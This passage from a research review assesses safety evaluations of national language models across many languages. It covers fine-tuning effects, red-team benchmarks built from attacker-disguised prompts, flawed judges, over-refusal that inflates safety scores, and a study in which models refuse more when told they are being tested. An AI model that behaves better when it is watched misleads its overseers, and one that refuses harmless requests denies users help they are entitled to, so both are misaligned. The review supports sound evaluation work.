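Fifteen native speakers also rated, from 1 to 5, the models' answers to questions about local customs and their continuations of passages from well-known novels. On Thai customs, GPT-4o scored 4.0 for cultural fit, Llama3-8B 3.5 and Typhoon 3.0. On Norwegian customs, GPT-4o scored 5.0, Llama3-8B 2.9 and the Nordic model 1.8.

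Home-grown models did have some advantages. Typhoon's answers about Thai customs scored 3.0 for fluency, against 1.0 for Llama3-8B. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 4.7 for cultural fit when continuing a Korean novel, against 4.3 for GPT-4o. Each language had only two or three raters, whose agreement was fair to moderate, so small differences in score mean little. The Nordic model might have done better in Swedish, which the study didn't include.

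### The same prompts in two languages

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to isolating the effect of the training language. The researchers made 1,000 harmless examples in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Irish. They then fine-tuned six small chat models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each language separately.

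They then sent the models 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language of the new data. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts and rewritten them where necessary. The table gives harmful compliance rates for some of the smallest models:

| Model and language of the new data | In English, before | In English, after | In the new language, before | In the new language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
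| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

After training on Hindi, Google's Gemma became much less safe in both English and Hindi. Training it on English data had nearly as bad an effect, raising its compliance with harmful requests in English to 65.5 percent, so most of the damage came from the extra training itself. Training on Hindi made Llama less safe in English but safer in Hindi. Qwen's apparent improvement may mean the model was breaking down, because it also complied less with harmless requests.

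After training on other languages, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally complied with fewer harmful prompts in English. But the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as it had before the training. Testing only in English could have misled a team into concluding that the adaptation had made the model safer.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have become better at languages other than English, which could explain some of the increase. Before the training, the models usually complied less in those languages than in English. A model that once gave a confused reply to a request might now give a usable one, which would make its users less safe even if its refusals had not weakened.

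Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in safety. Gemma 3 1B complied with more harmful prompts as its score on a general knowledge test rose, while Llama 3.2 1B complied with more as its score fell. Larger internal changes did not necessarily make a model less safe either. In five of the six models, training on English data most changed the difference between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts, yet those versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. The idea that weight changes simply weaken refusals is therefore incomplete.

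A national adaptation is a much bigger intervention than this one. ThaiLLM-8B, for example, was trained on an additional 64 billion tokens of Thai, and its base model had about eight times as many parameters as the Gemma and Llama models in the table. Hawkins and colleagues also used fairly aggressive training settings, although gentler ones still raised the smallest Gemma's compliance in Portuguese from 17.7 to 42.5 percent. Irish was the least-resourced language in the study, and reviewers found that 17 percent of the Irish training examples they checked were inaccurate, so the study provides little evidence about languages with even less data.

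Larger regional models also give many unsafe answers in their own languages. *IndoSafety* (2025) tested models in Indonesian and related languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. In one test set, the Southeast Asian model Sailor2 answered 32 to 40 percent of the prompts unsafely, and the Indonesian-centred SahabatAI 25 to 45 percent. The rates were 19 to 24 percent for Llama 3.1 and 11 to 13 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures don't compare each regional model with the model it was adapted from, so differences in the original models' safety tuning may account for part of the gap.

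### What the developers measured

Of the three recent national projects with detailed reports, only SEA-LION compares safety in the national languages before and after adaptation. AI Singapore (2026) gives scores for its 120-billion-parameter model and for the model it was adapted from, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. On both measures, higher scores are better, and 0 should mean no better than guessing.

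| Language | Safety, Nemotron | Safety, SEA-LION | Language understanding, Nemotron | Language understanding, SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 43.5 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 | 63.4 | 77.9 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 | 55.2 | 68.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 80.0 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

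The large gain in Tamil probably comes mostly from better Tamil, because a model can't recognise a harmful prompt that it doesn't understand. The Indonesian result is more worrying because the model's understanding improved by about 15 points but its safety score fell by 6. Even these figures don't show whether the model would refuse, since the safety test measures whether a model can recognise inappropriate prompts and answers.

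Whether adaptation appears to harm or improve safety also depends on which starting model is used for comparison. The smaller SEA-LION model scored 45.8 for safety in Thai, down from 56.7 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. But AI Singapore also merged it with the newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which scored only 14.1.

Replay means mixing a model's earlier training data, or its own output, into the new data. Drayson used it for Jupiter-N, whose two harm scores on AgentHarm fell slightly. The smaller fall, 1.6 points, equals only about two of the 110 tasks, and there was no version of the large model without replay for comparison.

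Drayson did compare training with and without replay on a 4-billion-parameter model, but measured only instruction following and mathematics. Replay raised the instruction score from 86.1 to 88.2 percent, close to the original 88.7. The mathematics score stayed about 4 points below the original, so replay evidently doesn't protect every ability equally. Other training settings also changed between the runs, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

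Qi and colleagues tested a related approach, adding new safety examples. Mixing 500 of them into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above the original model's 5.5 percent. Doubling the number of examples brought no further improvement.

There is even less evidence on distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model. In Thai experiments, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai showed that distillation transfers other abilities, but they didn't test refusals. AI Singapore combined distillation with merging and reported only the final result, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. *BYOL* (2026) reports that merging helps preserve a model's English-centred behaviour on bias and toxicity but is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

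### What a developer would have to measure

To find out whether adaptation weakened a model's refusals, a developer needs to send the same harmful prompts to the original and adapted models, in both English and the national language, and measure how often each model refuses. Comparing the English refusal rates shows whether the adapted model kept the original's refusals, while the national-language rates show what changed for the people the model is meant to serve.

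Testers should compare the adapted model with the exact chat model the team started from. If the team started from a base model, the company's own chat version is a better comparison, because users could have used that instead. Fluent speakers should check the translated prompts. Testers should count refusals, harmful answers and unusable replies separately, or they could mistake an improvement in the model's Thai for a loss of refusals.

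The test also needs harmless prompts, to detect over-refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) likewise calls for measuring a model's usefulness alongside its safety. That study tested models only in English, and so did *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which lists the effect in other languages as future work.

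Most national projects could easily run this test. Putting the 440 prompts that Hawkins and colleagues used to two models in two languages would produce 1,760 answers, or 3,520 with an equal number of harmless prompts added. A team would need to repeat the test after each major stage of training to find out which stage weakened the model's safety.

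## How do sovereign models score in safety tests, and what do the scores measure?

Sovereign models' safety scores range from among the best of any open model to among the worst. The scores are hard to compare because the tests measure different things. One measures refusals in English, another whether a model can pick dangerous prompts out of a list, and many count garbled answers as safe. The German model Teuken gave harmful answers to 45 percent of the prompts in one test and 18 percent in another, but more than half of its answers in the second were irrelevant or incoherent.

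### HarmBench scores in English

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested 20 open models, including their own, on HarmBench, a standard set of English requests for help with things such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons. Some requests are direct, and others are disguised with text that people wrote to get past refusals. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour, so lower is better.

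| Model | Origin | All prompts | Direct requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B | European consortium | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba, China | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, US | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
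| Teuken 7B | Germany | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google, US | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |

The public models span nearly the whole range of scores. Salamandra and Minerva are the same size and both come from public research institutions, but Minerva gave harmful answers more than twice as often. Being a national project therefore does little to predict how well a model refuses harmful requests.

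The overall score depends mostly on disguised requests, which appear to count about five times as much as direct ones. This matters a lot for Apertus because its developers chose not to train it to resist jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo such training, so they leave that protection to guard models. On direct requests, Apertus did slightly better than Qwen3 and much better than Llama or Gemma.

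Teuken, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often to direct requests than to disguised ones. It probably refused few direct requests to begin with, and it may have misinterpreted the longer disguised prompts.

A model can score low on HarmBench, which is good, and still be poor at recognizing harmful text. EuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter version scored 6.0, better than the larger version. But on ToxiGen, which tests whether models can identify subtly toxic statements, it was right only 51.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set. HarmBench also contains no harmless prompts, so it can't rule out that ALLaM and EuroLLM did well partly by refusing too much or by writing unusable answers.

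This test was in English, like Chae and colleagues' comparison of the Thai and Nordic models, so it doesn't show how ALLaM behaves in Arabic. The results are also from 2025, and Apertus 1.5 has since given far fewer unsafe answers than its predecessor in Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test.

### Why Apertus scores almost the same in 12 languages

For other languages, the Swiss team used a test by Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*. It has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, some collected from native sources and others translated or adapted from English. The test has two parts:

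- **Direct.** The model sees a list of prompts and picks out the unsafe ones, as in a multiple-choice exam.
- **Indirect.** The model receives a prompt as if from a user, and automatic judges check whether it refuses or gives an unsafe answer.

Reviewers rated each prompt's severity from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe). In the direct part, a level 3 prompt counts as 1 (fully unsafe), level 2 as 0.8, level 1 as 0.6 and level 0 as 0. Missing a plan for a serious crime therefore counts against a model more than missing a mildly controversial question.

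The scores that Hernández-Cano and colleagues published come from the direct part. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, where lower is again better:

| Category | English | Bengali | Lowest of 12 languages | Highest of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 39.1 | 40.8 | 38.1 (Vietnamese) | 44.0 (Korean) |
| Explicit content | 49.6 | 49.3 | 45.0 (Serbian) | 51.7 (Thai) |
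| Fairness | 57.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 (Bengali) | 57.8 (English) |
| Harm and misuse | 42.0 | 41.9 | 40.6 (Arabic) | 42.4 (Czech) |
| Privacy | 55.4 | 50.8 | 49.3 (Arabic) | 57.1 (Hungarian) |

The average scores across the five categories are between 46.6 and 48.9 for all 12 languages. Bengali has the best average and English the second worst, which is odd for a model whose training text was about 60 percent English.

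Apertus may really be equally good, or equally mediocre, at spotting harm in all 12 languages. LinguaSafe can produce uneven results for other models. When Ning and colleagues combined its two parts into one score, GPT-4o ranged from 15.6 in English to 30.5 in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B from 31.0 in Korean to 47.0 in Bengali. But those gaps could come mainly from the indirect part, which the published Apertus scores leave out.

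An insensitive test seems the more likely explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus is about a ninth the size of the larger model, yet its average score was less than 4 points worse. The Swiss team doesn't report what a model would score by guessing, and a model that guessed would do about equally well in every language.

In the team's own manual tests, Apertus generally resisted confirming dangerous medical myths, but less reliably in lower-resource languages. The LinguaSafe scores aren't evidence that Apertus refuses equally well in Bengali and English, because the evaluation didn't test refusals.

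The scoring program couldn't read the format of some multiple-choice answers, so the team added an instruction to reply only with letters or "None". Formatting errors then fell to 0.2 percent for the larger model and 0.01 percent for the smaller one. Without such a fix, a safety test partly measures how well a model follows instructions, which smaller models often do worse in less familiar languages.

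### A test with local crimes and local models

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of national models in their own languages. Its authors include staff of Microsoft, BMW and the Korea AI Safety Institute. They tested ten leading international models in ten countries, and 27 local models, three from each country except the United States.

To build the harmful prompts, a language model first searched the web for harms typical of each country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of rent. Other models wrote plain requests about these harms, and two native speakers per country rejected the poor ones and ranked the rest. An attacking model then disguised each request until it drew a harmful answer from each of three American models, which produced 450 disguised prompts per country.

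According to Choi and colleagues, native speakers chose the plain requests, and language models wrote and corrected the disguised versions. The disguised prompts may therefore sound less natural than the plain requests, although native speakers reportedly reviewed every final item.

The test's most useful feature is that it separates refusals from irrelevant or incoherent answers. The table shows ten of the local models. The last column gives the harmful share of answers, excluding irrelevant and incoherent ones.

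| Model | Country | Harmful answer | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused | Harmful share of relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Solar Open | South Korea | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 48% |
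| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% | 47% |
| LLM-jp-4 | Japan | 59.3% | 39.6% | 1.1% | 98% |
| A.X-K1 | South Korea | 90.0% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 92% |
| Trendyol-8B | Türkiye | 96.9% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 97% |

Param2 refused 3 percent of the requests and Sarvam-105B, another Indian model, refused 64 percent, yet Param2 looks safer if only harmful answers are counted. With unusable answers excluded, Teuken's result is 39 percent, which is closer to its HarmBench score of 45 percent.

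Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety". They found a strong negative correlation between harmful and unusable answers across the local models (r = −0.81), but they note that part of the correlation is automatic because an answer can't be both harmful and unusable. Better evidence comes from a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, on which CroissantLLM scored 21.6 percent and Kumru 23.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

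But poor comprehension can't explain every unusable answer. Solar Open scored 82 percent on the knowledge test in Korean, yet a third of its answers were unusable. The judge counted an answer as relevant only if it addressed the malicious intent, so a fluent, harmless reply to the cover story may have counted as irrelevant.

The test set-up may also have affected the scores. Param2 had at most 4,096 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, while several larger models had 65,536. CroissantLLM can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the researchers excluded 100 of its 450 results, nearly all because the prompts were too long.

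Ability doesn't guarantee safety either. A.X-K1 and GPT-5.4 had similar scores on the Korean knowledge test, 82.4 and 84.6 percent, but A.X-K1 gave harmful answers to 90 percent of the Korean attacks and GPT-5.4 to 45 percent.

The international models ranged just as widely, from an average of 2.8 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3. However, the attacks had all worked against GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models from OpenAI and Google may share those models' weaknesses, which would make them look worse than models from other companies.

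Whether an attack concerned a country-specific harm made surprisingly little difference. The international models gave harmful answers to 45.3 percent of attacks about harms specific to a country and 44.2 percent of attacks about harms found everywhere. The attacks about harms found everywhere also mentioned local banks, apps and laws, so the comparison understates the effect of local detail. Still, the small difference fits the LoDNA result, in which localising a prompt changed small models' internal states very little.

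### Noticing an offence that nobody asks about

A separate part of *XL-SafetyBench* tests whether models detect local taboos. It has 100 scenarios per country, each with a taboo hidden in an ordinary request. For example, someone in Türkiye might ask for help planning a large clean-up and mention throwing away old bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The model passes if it points out the problem.

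Most local models scored below 15 percent. The best, K-EXAONE, scored 30 percent on the Korean scenarios, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger local models generally did better than smaller ones, but those with more than 50 billion parameters averaged only 13.8 percent.

The ten international models recognised 83 percent of the taboos when asked about them more directly, compared with 50 percent of the same taboos in the longer scenarios. Grok 4.20 dropped the most, from 84 to 25 percent. A multiple-choice test of local customs would therefore probably overestimate how well a model avoids giving offence in use, although the longer scenarios also differed from the direct questions in other ways.

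### Southeast Asian prompts and contested answers

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, rely more on native writing. Their test covers seven Southeast Asian languages, each with matching English versions, and has three parts:

- **General.** The researchers took 600 English examples from existing safety tests, machine-translated them and had fluent speakers edit them. The editors could make a prompt ruder if that sounded more natural.
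- **In the wild.** Native speakers chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them.
- **Content generation.** The prompts ask for material that encourages people to do things they shouldn't do in a particular country. Four people labelled each example as safe or unsafe.

The four labellers disagreed more about cultural subjects than about general ones. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Insulting the royal family is a crime in Thailand, but criticising it is not. The researchers added a "sensitive" label for examples without a clear majority. When scoring the models, they treated sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive answers as harmful.

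The main score measures how well a model recognises harm. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises as the model ranks more harmful examples above harmless ones. On prompts, the models averaged 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

| Prompts in Southeast Asian languages | General | In the wild | Content generation |
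|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.5 | 97.0 | 65.3 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B, built on Gemma | 88.5 | 97.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 98.1 | 59.7 |

SEA-LION and Gemma score within a point of each other everywhere, so regional adaptation made almost no difference to this ability. All three models score far lower on content generation, including in English, which suggests that the subject matter lowers the scores more than the language does.

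Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because a model that guesses gets a score equal to the share of harmful examples, and treating sensitive prompts as safe makes that share smaller. Neither a score of 97 nor a score of 65 shows whether SEA-LION handles local culture well.

Fixed lists of prompts can also miss faults that a person would find by following up a suspicious answer. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries used English and their own languages to try to get culturally biased answers from four models, including SEA-LION. Red-teaming results depend on how hard people try with each model, so they are better for finding faults than for ranking models.

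The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint multilingual tests, led by Singapore. In one test, members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Members also had people check the automatic judge's assessments of the responses, and found that its reliability varied too.

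### Translations that change the harm

Most multilingual tests start from English prompts, and a poor translation can change a prompt's meaning. Ning and colleagues sampled prompts that a language model had translated without revision and found errors in 71 percent of the Bengali ones and 36 percent of the Malay ones. They then had a model assess and revise each translation before people reviewed it, which cut the error rates to 12 and 3 percent.

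A mistranslated prompt can raise or lower a model's safety score, depending on how the test counts answers. Suppose a translation turns a request to poison a neighbour into a request to annoy one. A model that answers has done little wrong, but a test that counts refusals would record a failure. A test that checks answers for harmful content would record a safe answer, making the model look safer in that language than it is.

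Even a 12 percent error rate is large compared with the differences researchers often report. A gap of 3 or 4 points between English and Bengali could come entirely from translation errors unless fluent speakers have checked the prompts.

Some summary figures also exaggerate differences between languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health in 12 Indian languages, and reported cross-language agreement of 12.8 percent. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, the standard is very strict. A model with an 85 percent chance of answering safely in each language, independently of the others, would answer safely in all 12 only 14 percent of the time. The low figure could therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency more than any one language being unsafe.

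Average scores can also hide problems. *LLMs Lost in Translation* compares ten models on 15,000 prompts in each of five well-resourced European languages and finds that safety varies by category as well as language. Llama 3.2, for example, was notably unsafe on tax crime in Italian, which would matter to the developer of an Italian public-service chatbot whatever the model's average score.

### Judges that miss harm outside English

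Researchers can't read tens of thousands of answers, so they usually use another model to judge them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found a fault in OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for violence and other harms. They asked for an English translation of a Portuguese dialogue in which one person threatens to break the other, who laughs. The tool didn't flag the Portuguese prompt, but its violence score rose by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the accurate English translation appeared.

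The moderation tool therefore flagged the same threat as violent in English but not in Portuguese. LinguaSafe uses this tool, along with open guard models, to judge answers in its indirect part.

Tasawong and colleagues' results show how much depends on the choice of judge. This table gives scores for recognising harmful answers in the general part of their test:

| Judge | English | Southeast Asian languages |
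|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 88.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92.1 | 86.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 88.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 82.8 | 69.5 |

GPT-4o scored about 2 points lower outside English than in English, and the smallest guard model scored 13 points lower. If a judge misses harmful answers in Burmese, the tested model will look safer in Burmese than it is, so a weak judge can hide the gap that a multilingual test is meant to find.

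Even strong AI judges often disagree with people. In Choi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 agreed with native speakers on 82.9 percent of 700 answers to harmful prompts. When the researchers simulated random errors at about the rate of disagreement, the ranking of the models barely changed. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of answers, but a judge that consistently misreads Turkish slang would distort every Turkish score in the same direction. The human check left out France, Indonesia and Türkiye, so the results for CroissantLLM and Kumru depend on French and Turkish judgments that no native speakers checked.

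### Good scores from refusing too much

Refusing too many requests can make a model look safe, just as failing to understand them can. In LinguaSafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a combined vulnerability score of 5.9 in Thai and 7.0 in Arabic, much better than its 14.0 in English. But in Thai and Arabic it also treated harmless prompts as dangerous unusually often. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training in those languages included too few borderline examples, which teach a model to recognize requests that sound alarming but are harmless.

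They also write that most models did significantly better in English than in other languages, but their figures show that only four of the nine models scored best in English. Over-refusal may explain some of the exceptions, as it seems to for Claude.

Choi and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that resemble their attacks. Sarvam-105B's coherent refusals are good evidence that it detected many of the Hindi attacks, but they don't show how often it would refuse harmless questions, such as a worried parent's question about drugs.

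### Models that refuse more when told it's a test

Signs that a model is being tested might also change its behavior. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied this in four open-weight models, using Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. One of the models was Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam made by further training a Mistral model.

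The researchers gave each model 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in all six languages. They placed one of five notes in the same language before each prompt and collected 47,880 answers. The plainest note said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The table shows how much the other four raised the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over all models and languages.

| What the note added | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
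|---|---|---|
| The company logs answers to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged answers | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The strongest note raised refusals of harmful prompts in all four models and all six languages. Refusals rose by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the Indian languages level with English. In Sarvam-M, the rise in every Indian language was at least as large as in English. A safety test that is obviously a test could therefore hide a language gap that ordinary users would still face.

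However, refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 6.9 to 11.3 percent in the Indian languages but by only 1.1 percentage points in English.

The experiment doesn't show that the models can recognise a test on their own, because the notes identified it as one. A note about a safety team may also work simply as a reminder to be careful, as an instruction to follow company policy would. Logging alone had little effect, which suggests that mentioning safety mattered more than being watched.

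The measurements seem fairly reliable, except in Telugu. A second automatic judge reproduced the main effects, and native speakers mostly agreed with the first judge's labels. Agreement was much lower in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Claude translated the harmful prompts, and native speakers checked only a small sample of the translations.

Prompts in published safety tests rarely mention testing so openly, so it would be wrong to subtract 14 points from every Indian-language score. But many models run with hidden instructions from the operator, and a tester who mentions safety in those instructions may get a better result than the public will. Testers should use the same instructions as the deployed service and publish them with the score. They can also check for the effect by running the same prompts with and without a note about testing, as Garg and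 colleagues did.

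## Whose values do sovereign models learn, and do values carry over between languages?

Nearly every developer wants a model to refuse to help make a poison. They agree much less on questions with no neutral answer, such as whether a country should ban face coverings in public, which Swiss voters decided in 2021. A sovereign model's answer to such a question may reflect the values of the public, the government, the developers or the foreign company whose model they started from.

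Most of the evidence covers well-resourced Western languages. Models often give similar political answers whichever of these languages they are asked in, and training in English alone can shift their answers in all of them. Some models are much less consistent, though, and researchers know little about low-resource languages.

In practice, harm and opinion are hard to separate. The Apertus team had a Qwen model rate prompts from 0 to 3 by how far the answer would depend on ideology. The model matched human labels 73 percent of the time, but the human raters were unanimous on only 52 percent of items. The team's examples of ideologically sensitive prompts include an instruction to flood online forums with misleading health information about vaccines, which most developers would simply call harmful.

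### The Swiss AI Charter

Members of the Apertus project wrote the Swiss AI Charter, whose first version is dated August 2025. They drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Its eleven articles cover the quality of answers, sound reasoning, respectful communication, preventing harm, conflicts between values, the limits of professional advice, collective decisions, personal autonomy, long-term thinking, human control, and honesty about being an AI.

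Most of this would suit a model from any country. The Swiss influence is clearest in the seventh article, on collective decisions, which favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones and careful steps over radical change. These preferences are moderate but still political, and a Swiss citizen who wants radical change in climate policy could reasonably object to them.

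Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents and asked how far chatbots should follow each article. Leaving out neutral answers, an average of 97.3 percent agreed. The team's further charter analysis had people rank the articles by importance. These are the three articles they ranked highest and the three they ranked lowest:

| Article | Chatbots should always follow it | Importance |
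|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1% | Highest |
| Preventing harm | 91.3% | High |
| Human agency | 70.2% | High |
| Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | Low |
| Collective decision-making | 61.0% | Low |
| Long-term orientation | 59.5% | Low |

The most distinctively Swiss article was therefore among those that mattered least to respondents. The team takes the high agreement as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but few people anywhere would object to accuracy or courtesy. Surveying people in other countries, or asking respondents to choose between two rival charters, would have been more informative.

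The charter entered training mainly through the controversial prompts in the preference stage:

1. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the prompts, sometimes in the voice of an invented person and sometimes in that of a persona based on the charter. The fine-tuned Apertus answered them too.
2. Qwen3-32B received the full charter, a prompt and one answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9 and reply with only a number.
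3. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each. In an invented example, probabilities of 20 percent for a 6, 50 percent for a 7 and 30 percent for an 8 would give 0.2×6 + 0.5×7 + 0.3×8 = 7.1.
4. The judge compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them, and the scores and rankings steered the training.

To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, for example by adding typos, false facts or faulty logic, and tested whether the judge's scores fell in the same order. This shows whether the judge detects poor quality, but not whether it would give a lower score to a fluent, accurate answer that took sides in a Swiss political dispute, which is what the charter was for.

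The published charter, the judge's instructions and the test cases the team derived from the article on preventing harm are all in English. Some of the training prompts were probably in other languages, because the team added part of a toxicity dataset that covers 17 languages. The developers tested Apertus's knowledge of Switzerland in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English, but none of their published tests appears to measure whether its answers follow the charter equally well in those languages.

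### One question in several languages

Switzerland suits such a test because the government publishes its voting booklets in all four national languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models, not including Apertus, the booklets for 48 federal votes and told them to answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini refused 98 percent of the time in the main German test, so the comparison covers the other eight.

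GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98 percent of the votes, and Mistral Large on only 50 percent. GPT-5.4's answers may partly reflect memorized results, since its German answers matched the real outcome of all but one vote. Mistral answered no to 83 percent of the proposals in German, with no significant difference between progressive and conservative ones. If a model answered at random in each language, with an 83 percent chance of answering no, its four answers would match about 48 percent of the time. Mistral's consistency is therefore little evidence of stable positions on the proposals.

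Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found more agreement between languages. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and kept the six models whose answers stayed most consistent when the wording changed. Overall, the answers in the other four languages didn't differ significantly from those in English. Environmental protection was an exception, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian.

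Similar answers could be a coincidence, so the researchers then changed the models' opinions. They used direct preference optimization to train left-wing and right-wing versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5 on statements from English-language party manifestos. Although the training was only in English, opinions on most issues moved in the intended direction in all five languages.

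This is the best evidence on what shapes a model's political answers, because the researchers changed the preference tuning and measured the effect. The transfer between languages helps a team that can afford preference data in only one language, but it is less welcome in a country like Switzerland, where French and German speakers often vote differently on welfare and European integration. Tuning a model towards one community's views would probably shift its answers to the other community too.

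The result may not extend to less-resourced languages such as Hausa or Lao, because Weeber and colleagues tested only well-resourced ones. They expect that a model would rarely develop separate opinions in a language it has seen little of. But refusals learned in English often fail in less-resourced languages, and values may transfer no better.

Several studies have used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social axis. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the language changed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that language often shifted positions by about 0.5 to 0.8 points across 14 languages. However, a model told to answer as a left-wing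 libertarian still came out closer to that corner than to the opposite one. These findings are compatible, since a small shift can reverse the order of two models that were close to each other.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' answers mostly varied less between languages. Answers from the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse fell in several quadrants of the political compass depending on the language, while those from the 32-billion version clustered on the libertarian left in nearly all languages. National projects often adapt small models, so their models' answers may vary more between languages than tests of the largest models suggest.

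The form of the question also changes the result. When Barmettler gave 66 models a standard Swiss election questionnaire in German, all of them came out left of the parliamentary centre, but on the referendums, leading models agreed most with centrist parties. A project that wants to know what values its model expresses should therefore test it with realistic requests in each language it serves, as well as a questionnaire.

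### Political limits and state media

On the Swiss questionnaire, a model's country of origin didn't predict its position. Chinese and Western models gave broadly similar answers on issues such as the minimum wage. Origin matters more when the subject is the developer's own state.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

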